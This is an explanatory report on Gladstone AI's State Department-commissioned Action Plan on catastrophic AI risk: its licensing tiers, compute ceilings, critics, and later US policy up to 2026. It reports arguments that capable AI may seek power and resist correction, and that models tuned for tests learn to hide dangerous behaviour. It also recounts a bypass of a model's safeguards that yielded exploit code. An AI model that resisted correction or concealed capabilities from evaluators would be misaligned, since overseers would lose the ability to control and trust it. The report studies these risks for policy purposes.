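# Gladstone AI and its reports on catastrophic risk from advanced AI

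## What is Gladstone AI, and what did it tell the State Department about AI risk?

Gladstone AI is a small company in Alexandria, Virginia, that trains and advises governments on artificial intelligence. Brothers Jeremie Harris, the chief executive, and Edouard Harris, the chief technology officer, run it. With Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, they wrote the report that made the company well known, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024). It told the US State Department that advanced AI could cause catastrophes up to and including human extinction. Their 2024 Action Plan proposed licences, legal limits on computing power and international controls to address the risk. A second report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (April 2025), covered how to protect a US project to build AI far beyond human ability from spies, saboteurs and the AI itself.

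### The company

The brothers came to government work from a start-up. In GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, a 2024 interview, Jeremie Harris said their earlier AI company dated from 2016 and that another firm had since acquired it. His publisher's biography, Penguin Random House's *Jeremie Harris*, names his first company as SharpestMinds, a marketplace for AI mentoring in which students paid nothing until they found a job. Beall was the first director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and also worked at Amazon Web Services, according to Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Mark Beall*.

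Jeremie Harris says he and his brother turned to policy because of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. They expected models to keep improving as developers made them larger and trained them with more computing power. (Researchers measure this training compute in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.) The brothers began briefing US officials in 2021.

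Accounts of the founding year differ, probably because there are two companies. HigherGov's *Gladstone Ai Usa*, a page of federal registration data, lists a Virginia corporation founded on 7 October 2021, and HigherGov's *Gladstone.Ai* lists a Delaware one founded on 23 August 2022. The business therefore dates from 2021, which is also when the briefings started.

Some of Gladstone's early technical work built on POWER, a measure proposed by Alex Turner and colleagues. POWER is roughly how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals, so a junction with many exits scores higher than a dead end. Gladstone extended the measure from one agent to several, including in simulated grid worlds shared by a "human" agent and an "AI" agent. It also released POWERplay, a free toolchain for estimating POWER in reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn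 by trial and reward.

The company's later federal contracts are with the Air Force. Sweetspot's *GLADSTONE.AI, INC*, a summary of public award data, lists three awards to the Delaware company but gives two totals, $1,286,000 and $1,436,000. The lower total probably leaves out an order that Federal Compass' *FLIGHT TEST MODERNIZATION USING ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE* dates to 30 January 2026, since that order was for $150,000, the difference between the totals. The order falls under a three-year contract from June 2025 for using AI in flight testing. The Air Force has committed $720,000 on the contract, for which HigherGov's *FA930125D0005* (2025) lists a ceiling of $4,999,999 and one bidder.

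### The commission

Gladstone at first had trouble finding a government office that would take responsibility for AI risk. In TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the Harris brothers recalled that people at their early briefings agreed the risks were significant but said another team or department was responsible. In late 2021 they reached the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which handles chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Jeremie Harris and Beall, then Gladstone's chief executive, briefed the bureau. In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors.

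The bureau posted its funding call, the State Department's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security* (2022), on 26 October and closed it on 28 November. It offered a single award of up to $250,000 for an assessment of proliferation and security risks from advanced AI. The scope included accidental harm and "misalignment", meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, so loss of control was part of the brief from the start. Gladstone won the award in an open competition, but it had earlier helped to interest the funding office in the subject. The award was legally a cooperative agreement, a form of grant, although TIME calls it a contract.

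Gladstone's own account, quoted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*, says the department commissioned the work in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, though that was when bidding opened. TIME puts the commission in November, and HigherGov dates an award to the Virginia company to 11 January 2023 without naming its purpose. If the award was State Department money, its date fits well with the thirteen months the authors say they spent.

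Gladstone first submitted a survey of the technology, Harris, Harris and Beall (2023), on 3 November 2023. The 247-page Action Plan reached the department on 26 February 2024 and the public on 11 March. Its first page carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' and do not reflect those of the State Department or the US government. Headlines about a "government-commissioned" report were accurate, but readers could easily take them to mean that the government endorsed it. The department did not answer TIME's question about whether it had added AI to its list. On 1 April the same bureau posted another call, the State Department's *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* (2024), this time for $2 million, so it was still interested in the subject.

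### The argument

Gladstone AI defines a "frontier lab" as an organization that builds cutting-edge general-purpose AI and whose research aims at artificial general intelligence (AGI) or could plausibly lead to it. Its examples are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across all economic and strategically relevant domains, for instance by making long-term plans that are likely to work in the real world.

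Harris and colleagues begin their argument with competition among the frontier labs, which say openly that they intend or expect to reach AGI by the end of the decade or sooner. The first lab to get there may take most of the economic reward, so each lab has an immediate reason to scale up its systems and no comparable reason to pay for safety or security measures that earn nothing. They acknowledge that some labs spend on safety anyway, out of genuine concern. This is the best-documented step in the argument, because they could cite the labs' executives and published plans for much of it.

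They then argue that the labs' models would be dangerous in hostile hands. Weaponization, the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm, could involve a system that helps design or even carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks. A model is easy to copy because everything it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. A spy might steal them from a poorly defended lab. A developer can also release them publicly as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and the developer cannot recall. They told TIME that they were swayed on this point by how easily and cheaply a user with the weights can remove a model's safety guardrails.

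The other danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Harris and colleagues wrote that systems at the level of AGI "may be uncontrollable if they are developed using current techniques", and could treat humans as adversaries by default. The usual argument, which POWERplay was built to study, is that resources, influence and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to seek them and to resist correction. Harris and colleagues cite the paper by Turner's group among the grounds for their opening warning, but its results concern ideal agents in simplified mathematical settings and don't establish whether large trained models behave the same way. *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024) quotes Harris and colleagues as conceding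 that they relied on "theoretical arguments guided by experiments on today's less capable AI systems", a method with "significant limitations".

Gladstone AI does not think testing a model before release can settle whether it is dangerous. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can never prove that it doesn't, and a lab that knows the questions in advance can adjust its model to pass. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* also reports Gladstone's view that such adjustment more easily teaches a model to hide dangerous behaviour than removes it.

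Harris and colleagues then argue for government action. They say competition keeps the labs from slowing down on their own, even though lab leaders have publicly acknowledged the dangers, and that ordinary lawmaking may arrive too late. Because the worst outcomes would be severe and irreversible, and nobody knows how likely they are, they want a wide margin of safety, with several overlapping controls so that no single failure is fatal. They grant that too much regulation could harm innovation and competitiveness, but answer that weak security helps foreign rivals, who can take for free what American labs paid to develop.

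Weak security and the prospect of weaponization would be enough to justify rules on guarding model weights, even if there were no risk of losing control of AI. A ban on training the largest models, the plan's most drastic idea, depends much more on the loss-of-control argument, which had the least evidence behind it. Gladstone acknowledged that prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, consider the risk of extinction very low. It replied that many others in the field disagree, which shows that the worry is respectable but doesn't settle whether it is right.

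### The interviews

The new evidence in 2024 was what people had told Gladstone in private. Over the whole project, Gladstone spoke with more than two hundred people. They were officials in the United States, Britain and Canada, employees of large cloud companies, members of AI safety groups, specialists in computing and security, and people inside the frontier labs, whom Gladstone reached through both official and private channels. The executive summary does not give the number of lab employees.

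Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that Gladstone's team already knew the field's main contributors, many of them personally, and tried to cover the full range of informed opinion, including company leaders and people sceptical of the risks. At the labs, they spoke to executives and to staff working on policy, safety and capabilities. They also held workshops in which government specialists in weapons of mass destruction challenged their analysis and recommendations. This is a sensible way to collect expert views, but not to measure how common each view is. Personal ties helped with access, and Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Edouard Harris* mentions continuing collaborations with technical teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Jeremie Harris also described the project to TIME as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their employers would avoid catastrophe,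 a role that would have brought the team more worried researchers than unworried ones.

One person complained that a lab had a "lax approach to safety" because it did not want to slow down. Another thought their lab lacked the means to contain an AGI, although it expected to build one soon. Someone with direct knowledge of a lab's practices believed it was gaming its safety tests. Gladstone also reported that many technical staff privately considered their labs' defences "inadequate to resist a sustained IP exfiltration campaign by a sophisticated attacker", meaning a determined effort to steal the models. It added that unless the government helped the labs, such theft would probably succeed, if it had not already.

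That June, The Washington Times (2024) reported Gladstone's account of people running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. Edouard Harris also passed on an insider's story about a lab security official who was not worried about Chinese theft because no model resembling the lab's work had appeared in China. That reasoning is poor, since a thief could keep a stolen model secret. But the story passed through several people before it was published, and neither the lab nor the official is named. Google DeepMind responded in Tech Newsday's *Top AI Labs Have Minimal Defense Against Espionage, Researchers Say* that it takes security seriously and that safety has always been central to its work.

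Gladstone's poll of experts at frontier labs was repeated more widely than any of the anecdotes. It asked for their personal estimates of the chance that an AI incident would lead to "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, reported that the answers ranged from 4% to 20%, but gave no average. In a social media thread, Gladstone said it had polled "a handful" of researchers in December, and described the question as being about a catastrophic outcome. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, which discusses the thread, notes that the answer depends heavily on the wording, and asks whether AI swinging a presidential election would count as global and irreversible. Under Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe, at least a thousand deaths or $200 billion in damage, he would have put his own estimate near the bottom of the range. No such catastrophe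 came to light in 2024, but that does little to refute the forecasts, since even an estimate of 20% implies an 80% chance of no catastrophe. The poll shows that a few insiders were alarmed, but it cannot be read as the frontier labs' estimate of the risk.

Mowshowitz, who writes at length about AI and worries that it could cause extinction, is a useful judge because he wanted the report to succeed. He mostly agreed with its picture of the labs and knew from other sources that many employees shared the concerns. But he thought it failed to make a case that would persuade an informed sceptic. The section on missing safeguards against loss of control drew on three people out of about two hundred, and a sceptic could fairly assume that these were the three most frightened, quoted on their worst fears. He wanted to know what percentage of those interviewed thought their lab was unprepared. He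 also found it strange that nobody had reported a stolen model turning up elsewhere if security was as weak as the report claimed, and he guessed that capable attackers were waiting until the stakes were higher.

Gladstone replied to him publicly. It corrected his reading of the plan's numerical thresholds, thanked him for his "sensible and welcome" views and pushback, and called his summary good and accurate overall. The reply gave no counts. Jeremie Harris also defended the use of anonymous evidence, telling TIME that many of the brothers' sources feared they would lose influence over later decisions inside the labs if they spoke out publicly. That is a believable reason for withholding names, but Gladstone could still have published how many people said what.

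Critics also asked who gains from such warnings. Timnit Gebru, a former Google computer scientist, told the New Yorker that "the same people cycle between selling AGI utopia and doom", and that technology billionaires fund them all. The claim about billionaire funding doesn't fit this report well, since the State Department paid for it. Gladstone's own commercial interest is clearer, because the 2024 Action Plan recommends more AI education and training for officials, which Gladstone sells. HigherGov lists computer training as the company's main registered line of business. The advice may well be sound, given how many departments had sent the brothers elsewhere, but Gladstone was a likely supplier of the training it recommended.

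Beall left Gladstone to run Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC he launched the day the report was published. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums to influence US elections. The group told TIME that it aimed to raise millions of dollars and get AI safety legislation passed by the end of 2024, but it did not disclose its funding commitments. One of the three people who decided how to present the insiders' testimony was therefore about to campaign for laws that the testimony supports, though this has no bearing on whether the insiders were right about their labs.

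## How would the proposed licences and compute limits have worked?

The laws that Beall left to campaign for come late in the 2024 Action Plan. Harris and colleagues sorted their proposals into five groups, called lines of effort, and put them in sequence. Federal officials would first issue temporary rules under existing powers, Congress would then replace those with permanent law, and treaties would extend the law to other countries.

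### The five lines of effort

The executive branch would have spent the first one to three years on interim safeguards. It would have opened an AI Observatory to follow the technology, imposed temporary safety rules on developers of advanced AI, formed a task force to oversee those rules, and tightened controls on the supply chain, including chips and cloud computing. According to Mowshowitz, who went through the full plan, Gladstone listed four existing laws that might give the president enough authority, including the Defense Production Act, but warned that they might not apply. The fallback was to ask companies to comply voluntarily. Mowshowitz did not expect the major labs to agree to pause at 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) without much stronger evidence of danger.

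The next group concerns government preparedness. Departments would form joint working groups, train their staff, agree on the warning signs of an AI emergency and write contingency plans for particular scenarios. These plans would also affect the legal limits later in the sequence, which depend on how much warning the planners need.

Harris and colleagues then ask for federal money for safety research, including work on preventing misalignment, and for official safety standards. Some of the research would use public models, and researchers could share it freely. Other research would need access to the labs' private models, perhaps in secure facilities built with government help. The most sensitive work would stay classified.

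The fourth line of effort, planned for four or more years ahead, would have Congress create a licensing agency and pass a liability law. These two proposals contain most of the plan's disputed ideas.

For the final, international stage, Harris and colleagues wanted a treaty, an International AI Agency to check that countries complied, and an arrangement among allies to control the supply of chips. One way to enforce the rules, according to TIME, is for the United States to tie chip export licences to built-in technology that shows whether a buyer is using the chips in a large training run. Gladstone recognised that heavy regulation might strengthen foreign chipmakers and so weaken American influence over the chip supply. Mowshowitz found no explanation of why China would sign the treaty or what would happen if it didn't. That is a serious gap, because a compute limit that binds only some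 countries lets the others overtake them.

Summarising the proposals for VentureBeat, Edouard Harris said the country should stabilise the situation, get better at AI safety and security, and then set up the legal and international frameworks needed to scale up AI safely. He therefore saw the limits as a stage on the way to more powerful systems.

### The licensing tiers

The proposed Frontier AI Systems Administration (FAISA) would have the power to write rules and to license the training and deployment of advanced AI. Gladstone's example scheme sorts models into four tiers, mainly by training compute. Compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model will be, but a developer can calculate it before training, when there is no model to test.

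| Tier | Training compute in the example | Rule for the developer | A model at that scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10^23 FLOP | No special duties | Most AI projects |
| 2 | 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Light duties, including a knowledge test | One of Meta's smaller Llama 3 models |
| 3 | 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, or 70% on the test | A licence, and strong protection for the weights | GPT-3.5 |
| 4 | Above 10^25 FLOP | A ban on training | GPT-4 |

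The knowledge test is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects. It would identify models that are more capable than their training compute suggests. A developer who used only 5×10^23 FLOP would still need a licence if its model scored 70%. But developers below 10^23 FLOP would not have to run the test, and a high score could only trigger the licence requirement, never the ban.

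Licensed developers would need permission to train a model and to deploy it, and they would have to keep its weights from leaking. Gladstone called a leak at this level "an irreversible event that could create significant national security risk". Mowshowitz placed GPT-3.5 a little under halfway through the tier on a logarithmic scale, which implies about 2.5×10^24 FLOP. But he thought a leak of its weights would not be a very big deal, since better models would soon be available.

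Sources disagree on whether the ban would have covered GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates from the hardware and length of the training run that GPT-4 took 2.1×10^25 FLOP. That is about twice the example limit, so Mowshowitz counted GPT-4 as banned, along with Google's Gemini Ultra. TIME, which also had the full plan, says the example limit was just above the compute used for GPT-4 and Gemini. By Epoch AI's estimates, such a limit would have to exceed 5×10^25 FLOP, the figure for Gemini Ultra.

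Gladstone may have assumed lower figures for both models, since Epoch AI labels these estimates low-precision. Edouard Harris's reply to Mowshowitz quoted TIME's description with approval and did not correct the placing of GPT-4, which left the matter unsettled. Depending on the reading, OpenAI and Google would either have needed a licence to train models like their best ones again or have been legally barred from doing so. A much larger successor would have been illegal either way.

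FAISA could raise the ceiling as evidence accumulated that the most advanced models were safe, or lower it if existing models turned out to have dangerous abilities. Gladstone also hoped that a ceiling would ease the race between developers and slow the chip industry's work on faster hardware.

### The breakout timeline

Gladstone derived its example from what it calls the breakout timeline, the time an actor would need to train from scratch a model equal to the current best. The phrase echoes nuclear arms control, where breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough material for a bomb. Gladstone aimed for a breakout timeline of 18 months to a GPT-4 equivalent under worst-case assumptions. In practice, contingency planners would decide how much lead time the government needed, and FAISA would set thresholds to provide it.

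A simple calculation shows how demanding that target is. The numbers are illustrative and are not Gladstone's own.

Training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves. An Nvidia H100, a standard chip for training AI in 2024, can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, or 4×10^14 at 40% utilisation. At that rate, one chip performs about 1.9×10^22 FLOP in 18 months (about 4.7×10^7 seconds). Performing GPT-4's 2.1×10^25 FLOP in 18 months would therefore take roughly 1,100 chips. To maintain the breakout timeline, governments would have to limit an actor to about that many.

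An actor with 10,000 H100s would need only two months to repeat GPT-4's training. Epoch AI estimates that one data centre, the Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. In theory, that site could repeat the training in less than a day.

Better algorithms shorten training time just as extra chips do. If researchers learned to reach GPT-4's level with a tenth of the compute, the same 1,100 chips would finish in under two months, and the actor's allowance would have to fall to about 110 chips for training to take 18 months again.

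The formula also shows how the plan's other measures are related. Export controls limit the number and speed of an adversary's chips, and limits on publishing research slow the fall in the FLOP required for training. Securing model weights matters because anyone who can steal or download a finished model doesn't need to train one.

### Liability and emergency powers

Congress would also pass a law making AI developers liable for harm. According to Mowshowitz, the civil part would impose a duty of care requiring developers to prevent accidental harm, stop their systems from breaking into other people's computers, secure their model weights and prevent unauthorised use. He read this as close to strict liability, under which a developer pays for damage even if it was not careless. A developer below the licensing threshold could voluntarily apply for a licence to protect itself against such claims.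 He saw some promise in this option as an alternative to very low thresholds, because developers would have to judge how dangerous their own models were and would pay if they judged wrongly.

Criminal penalties would apply to the worst conduct. Mowshowitz thought it reasonable, given the stakes, to make ignoring an order to stop a felony. But he wanted a tighter definition of the offence of breaching "the conditions", since a developer could otherwise face prison over a paperwork failure.

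In an emergency the government could suspend a licence, order a developer to switch off particular abilities or take precautions, or impose a general moratorium. Companies could sue afterwards for their economic losses if the order proved unjustified. Mowshowitz disliked the framing but wanted the government to have some such power, since a dangerous system might spread faster than a court could act. A small company might fail before it received any compensation, though.

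### Open weights and published research

Gladstone urged the authorities to consider outlawing publishing the weights of powerful models, possibly with jail time for violations. Edouard Harris told TIME that open source was "overall massively positive for the world", and that the team had spent a long time looking for ways to avoid the recommendation. His reason for it was that a model that looks safe on release may prove dangerous later, because someone else can cheaply fine-tune it (train it further) for a new purpose, such as an attack.

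He accepted in his interview with VentureBeat that open models help safety and security researchers, but thought the risks would outweigh the benefits as models grew more powerful. He added that nobody yet knew how to measure how dangerous someone could make an open model. This is the strongest part of his case, because a developer can test the model it releases but not every version that others might later make from it. But the danger of a release also depends on what is already public. Mowshowitz pointed out that the existence of a clearly stronger open model is some evidence that releasing a weaker one is safe, and a ban at a fixed number of FLOP would not adjust for this.

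Gladstone conceded that, as algorithms improve, it "could ultimately become impractical" to contain advanced AI by controlling compute. It therefore suggested that FAISA explore blocking the publication of research that makes algorithms more efficient, but admitted that this could harm American industry and might be unfeasible. One of its examples of important work from outside the big labs was FlashAttention, a faster way to perform a central step in language models. Mowshowitz understood the motive but thought the proposal went too far.

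The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) estimated that export controls could make training about ten times as expensive by 2027 for anyone limited to older chips. But if better algorithms remained widely available, those actors would still match once-leading models after only two or three years. The estimate supports Gladstone's diagnosis that chip controls delay others only for a limited time while research is open. It does not show that a government could keep the research secret, especially when much of it comes from scattered academics and hobbyists.

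American constitutional law is a further obstacle. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", a government ban on speech before it happens, which US courts seldom allow. They think the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. A rule against publishing weights would therefore be easier to defend in court than a rule against publishing ideas, although they class limits on open release as prior restraint too.

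### The dispute over the numbers

Critics mostly objected to the thresholds. Ben Brooks, an AI policy commentator who read the full plan, did so soon after publication. Mowshowitz supported the idea of tiers but called the thresholds extremely aggressive. He would have started the light duties at 10^24 FLOP. For licences, he considered 10^25 the lowest defensible threshold and 10^26 more practical, since a presidential order already required developers to report training runs of that size. He thought a ban below 10^27 was unrealistic and a threshold of 10^28 more likely.

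He objected to a ban at 10^25 mainly because it would take the industry backwards. The government would have to either force existing models off the market or leave their owners with a permanent monopoly. He expected thresholds this low to gravely harm American competitiveness, with most of the work moving to Britain and other friendly countries rather than to China. Still, he would have preferred the plan to doing nothing if governments could agree on it internationally.

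Edouard Harris replied that all the numbers were illustrations, not recommendations, meant to show how a regulator could calculate a consistent set of thresholds from the plan's principles. He said the field was moving so fast that any fixed figure might be out of date by the time officials had absorbed a report of this length. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but warned that people would treat example numbers as proposals despite any disclaimers, and said Gladstone should therefore have picked numbers it would actually want.

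Harris was right about the text, since the executive summary says regulators should set and update their own thresholds. But his answer covers only the level of the ceiling, and Gladstone did recommend that Congress make training above some ceiling illegal. Changing the number would not answer the objection that the government should never ban a training run because of its size.

Some of Mowshowitz's readers argued for a lower limit. Legislators rarely tighten a threshold once it is law, and algorithms get more out of each FLOP every year, so a lasting limit might have to start below the compute used to train GPT-4. A legal limit would also give researchers a strong reason to make algorithms more efficient, which would weaken the limit faster.

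Gladstone's ban looks less extreme beside later proposals for international agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to enforce such agreements, lists four proposals that would ban training above a set amount of compute. One sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The two proposals with the 10^27 limit also cap processing speed, which restricts how quickly anyone could train a forbidden model. At the stricter cap of 10^19 FLOP per second, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than three years.

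### How the examples have aged

Around the time the plan came out, Lawfare could name only three or four systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP: GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Claude 3 and Inflection-2. Developers announced about two more a month during 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 and could not rule out another 22. They came from Chinese, French and Saudi developers as well as American ones. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, trained with 3.8×10^25 FLOP, would have broken the example ban, and also the rule on weights because Meta published it for anyone to download.

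Many models also reached the lower tiers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, where light duties would begin. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, or roughly fifty times the limit in the example ban. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, developers would pass Mowshowitz's minimum of 10^27 FLOP about five months after Grok 4, and 10^28 less than two years after it.

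Dozens of models therefore crossed the example limit without causing the kind of catastrophe the ban was meant to prevent, which supports Mowshowitz's view that 10^25 was too low. This is weaker evidence about the far larger training runs that followed.

A regulator would have had trouble keeping any compute threshold fixed. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by 2028. Epoch AI's central projection is about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so it concluded that regulators must either raise their thresholds over time or deal with a great many models. Raising them would keep FAISA's workload manageable, but better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model, which is a reason to lower the thresholds.

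## How much of the plan has the United States adopted?

The United States has adopted neither of the plan's central proposals, the ceiling on training and the licensing agency. But by mid-2026 federal officials were deciding when companies could release some of their most capable models, although no law gave them that role.

When the 2024 Action Plan came out, Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw training runs above a threshold. Existing policy used thresholds to trigger reporting and other duties, and he expected that to continue "absent some kind of exogenous shock". Mowshowitz replied that a year or two earlier Allen would probably have called a reporting threshold unlikely too, and that more shocks would come. A shock in April 2026 changed federal policy considerably,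 but the government still did not limit training.

### From reporting duties to early access

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, created the reporting duty. Developers had to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. They did not need permission, and the threshold was ten times the one in Gladstone's example ban. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Gladstone later listed as a possible basis for its interim rules. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

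Trump's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, followed in July 2025. It encouraged developers to publish open-weight models, the opposite of what Gladstone wanted. It overlapped with Gladstone's plan in places, calling for federal testing of frontier models for national security risks, research on how to understand and control AI, and a study of location checks on exported chips. A location check would show whether a chip had reached a forbidden country. Gladstone's on-chip monitoring was meant to show whether a chip was part of a large training run, which is harder to establish.

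California went further than the federal government. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. That protection would have helped some of Gladstone's anonymous sources. SB 53 doesn't require a licence, though, and its future is uncertain because Trump has ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* lists California's among the likely targets.

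In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Trump's advisers drafted an executive order in response. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the White House cancelled a signing planned for 21 May after technology executives objected and the president and his advisers had doubts. A leaked draft would have given the government 90 days of early access to new models, but the version Trump signed on 2 June gave it up to 30 days.

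*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers may then show such a model to the government before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Trump expressly ruled out reading this part of the order as authority for mandatory licensing.

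Unlike Gladstone's compute tiers, a test of ability does not become obsolete as algorithms improve. But officials can test only a model that already exists, and its skill at hacking is a poor guide to whether developers could lose control of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that federal attention has moved from safety, such as aligning AI with human values, towards security against outside threats. It also warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part or 30 days proved too short.

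### The withdrawal of two models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department forced two models off the market. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a letter on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

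Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tried, including several weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day. Anthropic has an interest in making the safeguard failure look minor, and outsiders have little information with which to check its account because, according to the company, the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

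Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the letter's legal basis was weak. Commerce had used a type of letter that confidentially tells a single company it needs a licence to export something. The regulation it cited deals with military-intelligence users in a few countries such as Russia and China, yet the letter covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident. It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's computers. Commerce could argue that rivals can train a copy of a model on its answers, but its own past rules do not treat potential access to a technology as a release of it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June makes much the same argument.

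The episode resembles the emergency suspensions in Gladstone's plan, but Congress had passed no law providing for them or for compensation afterwards.

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not want such a process to "become the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad release in July.

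### Licensing without a licensing law

Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, described the result in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step amounts to licensing, he writes, but together the steps let the president determine what standards a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public can use it. After what happened to Anthropic, a developer can hardly treat a government request as optional.

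Officials reportedly finished the details of the early-access scheme in early August but kept them secret. In an October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) pointed out that the public still did not know which models the scheme covered, who had access to the framework itself, or whether a participating company could also share its models with foreign governments.

People with quite different politics agree with Conner. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, also describes an involuntary system of approval before release. Two cases in one summer are weak evidence of a lasting system. But the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, supported Conner's reading in a post quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), saying that his office had worked with Anthropic to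 "analyze and approve" the model.

An agency created by Congress would have firmer legal authority than the present arrangement. A commentary in Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit scheme without plausible backing in statute, which is one reason to call the present arrangement voluntary. A statute could also require the agency to publish its standards in advance and let developers challenge a refusal in court. Conner worries that without such limits, a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back a company while its competitor went ahead. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to public disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

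Anthropic likewise says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Anthropic, which Gladstone's proposed agency would have regulated, therefore accepts part of the case for such an agency.

Timing matters even more for Gladstone's purposes. The agency it proposed would have decided before training began. Federal officials now step in shortly before release, or after it in Fable 5's case. By then, a spy could already have stolen the weights, or the developer could have lost control of the system.

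### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety. It mainly covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

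The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and a White House task force agreed on some. Each company is to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

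The accord is much less demanding than Gladstone's voluntary fallback, since it doesn't require anyone to pause training. Gladstone complains that labs prepare their models for tests they have seen in advance. Outside audits could address this if the auditors choose their own tests, but the companies will hire the auditors.

### The plan beside current policy

| Line of effort | Nearest counterpart in December 2026 | Main difference |
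|---|---|---|
| Interim safeguards | White House task force, September accord, early access to models | Voluntary, with no pause in training |
| Government preparedness | Classified NSA testing and a clearinghouse for software flaws | Mostly about cyberattacks, with little on loss of control |
| Safety research and standards | Federal model testing and the accord's control standards | Companies can decline to take part |
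| Licensing agency and liability law | Informal federal approval of releases, and California's SB 53 | No federal statute, training licence or compute ceiling |
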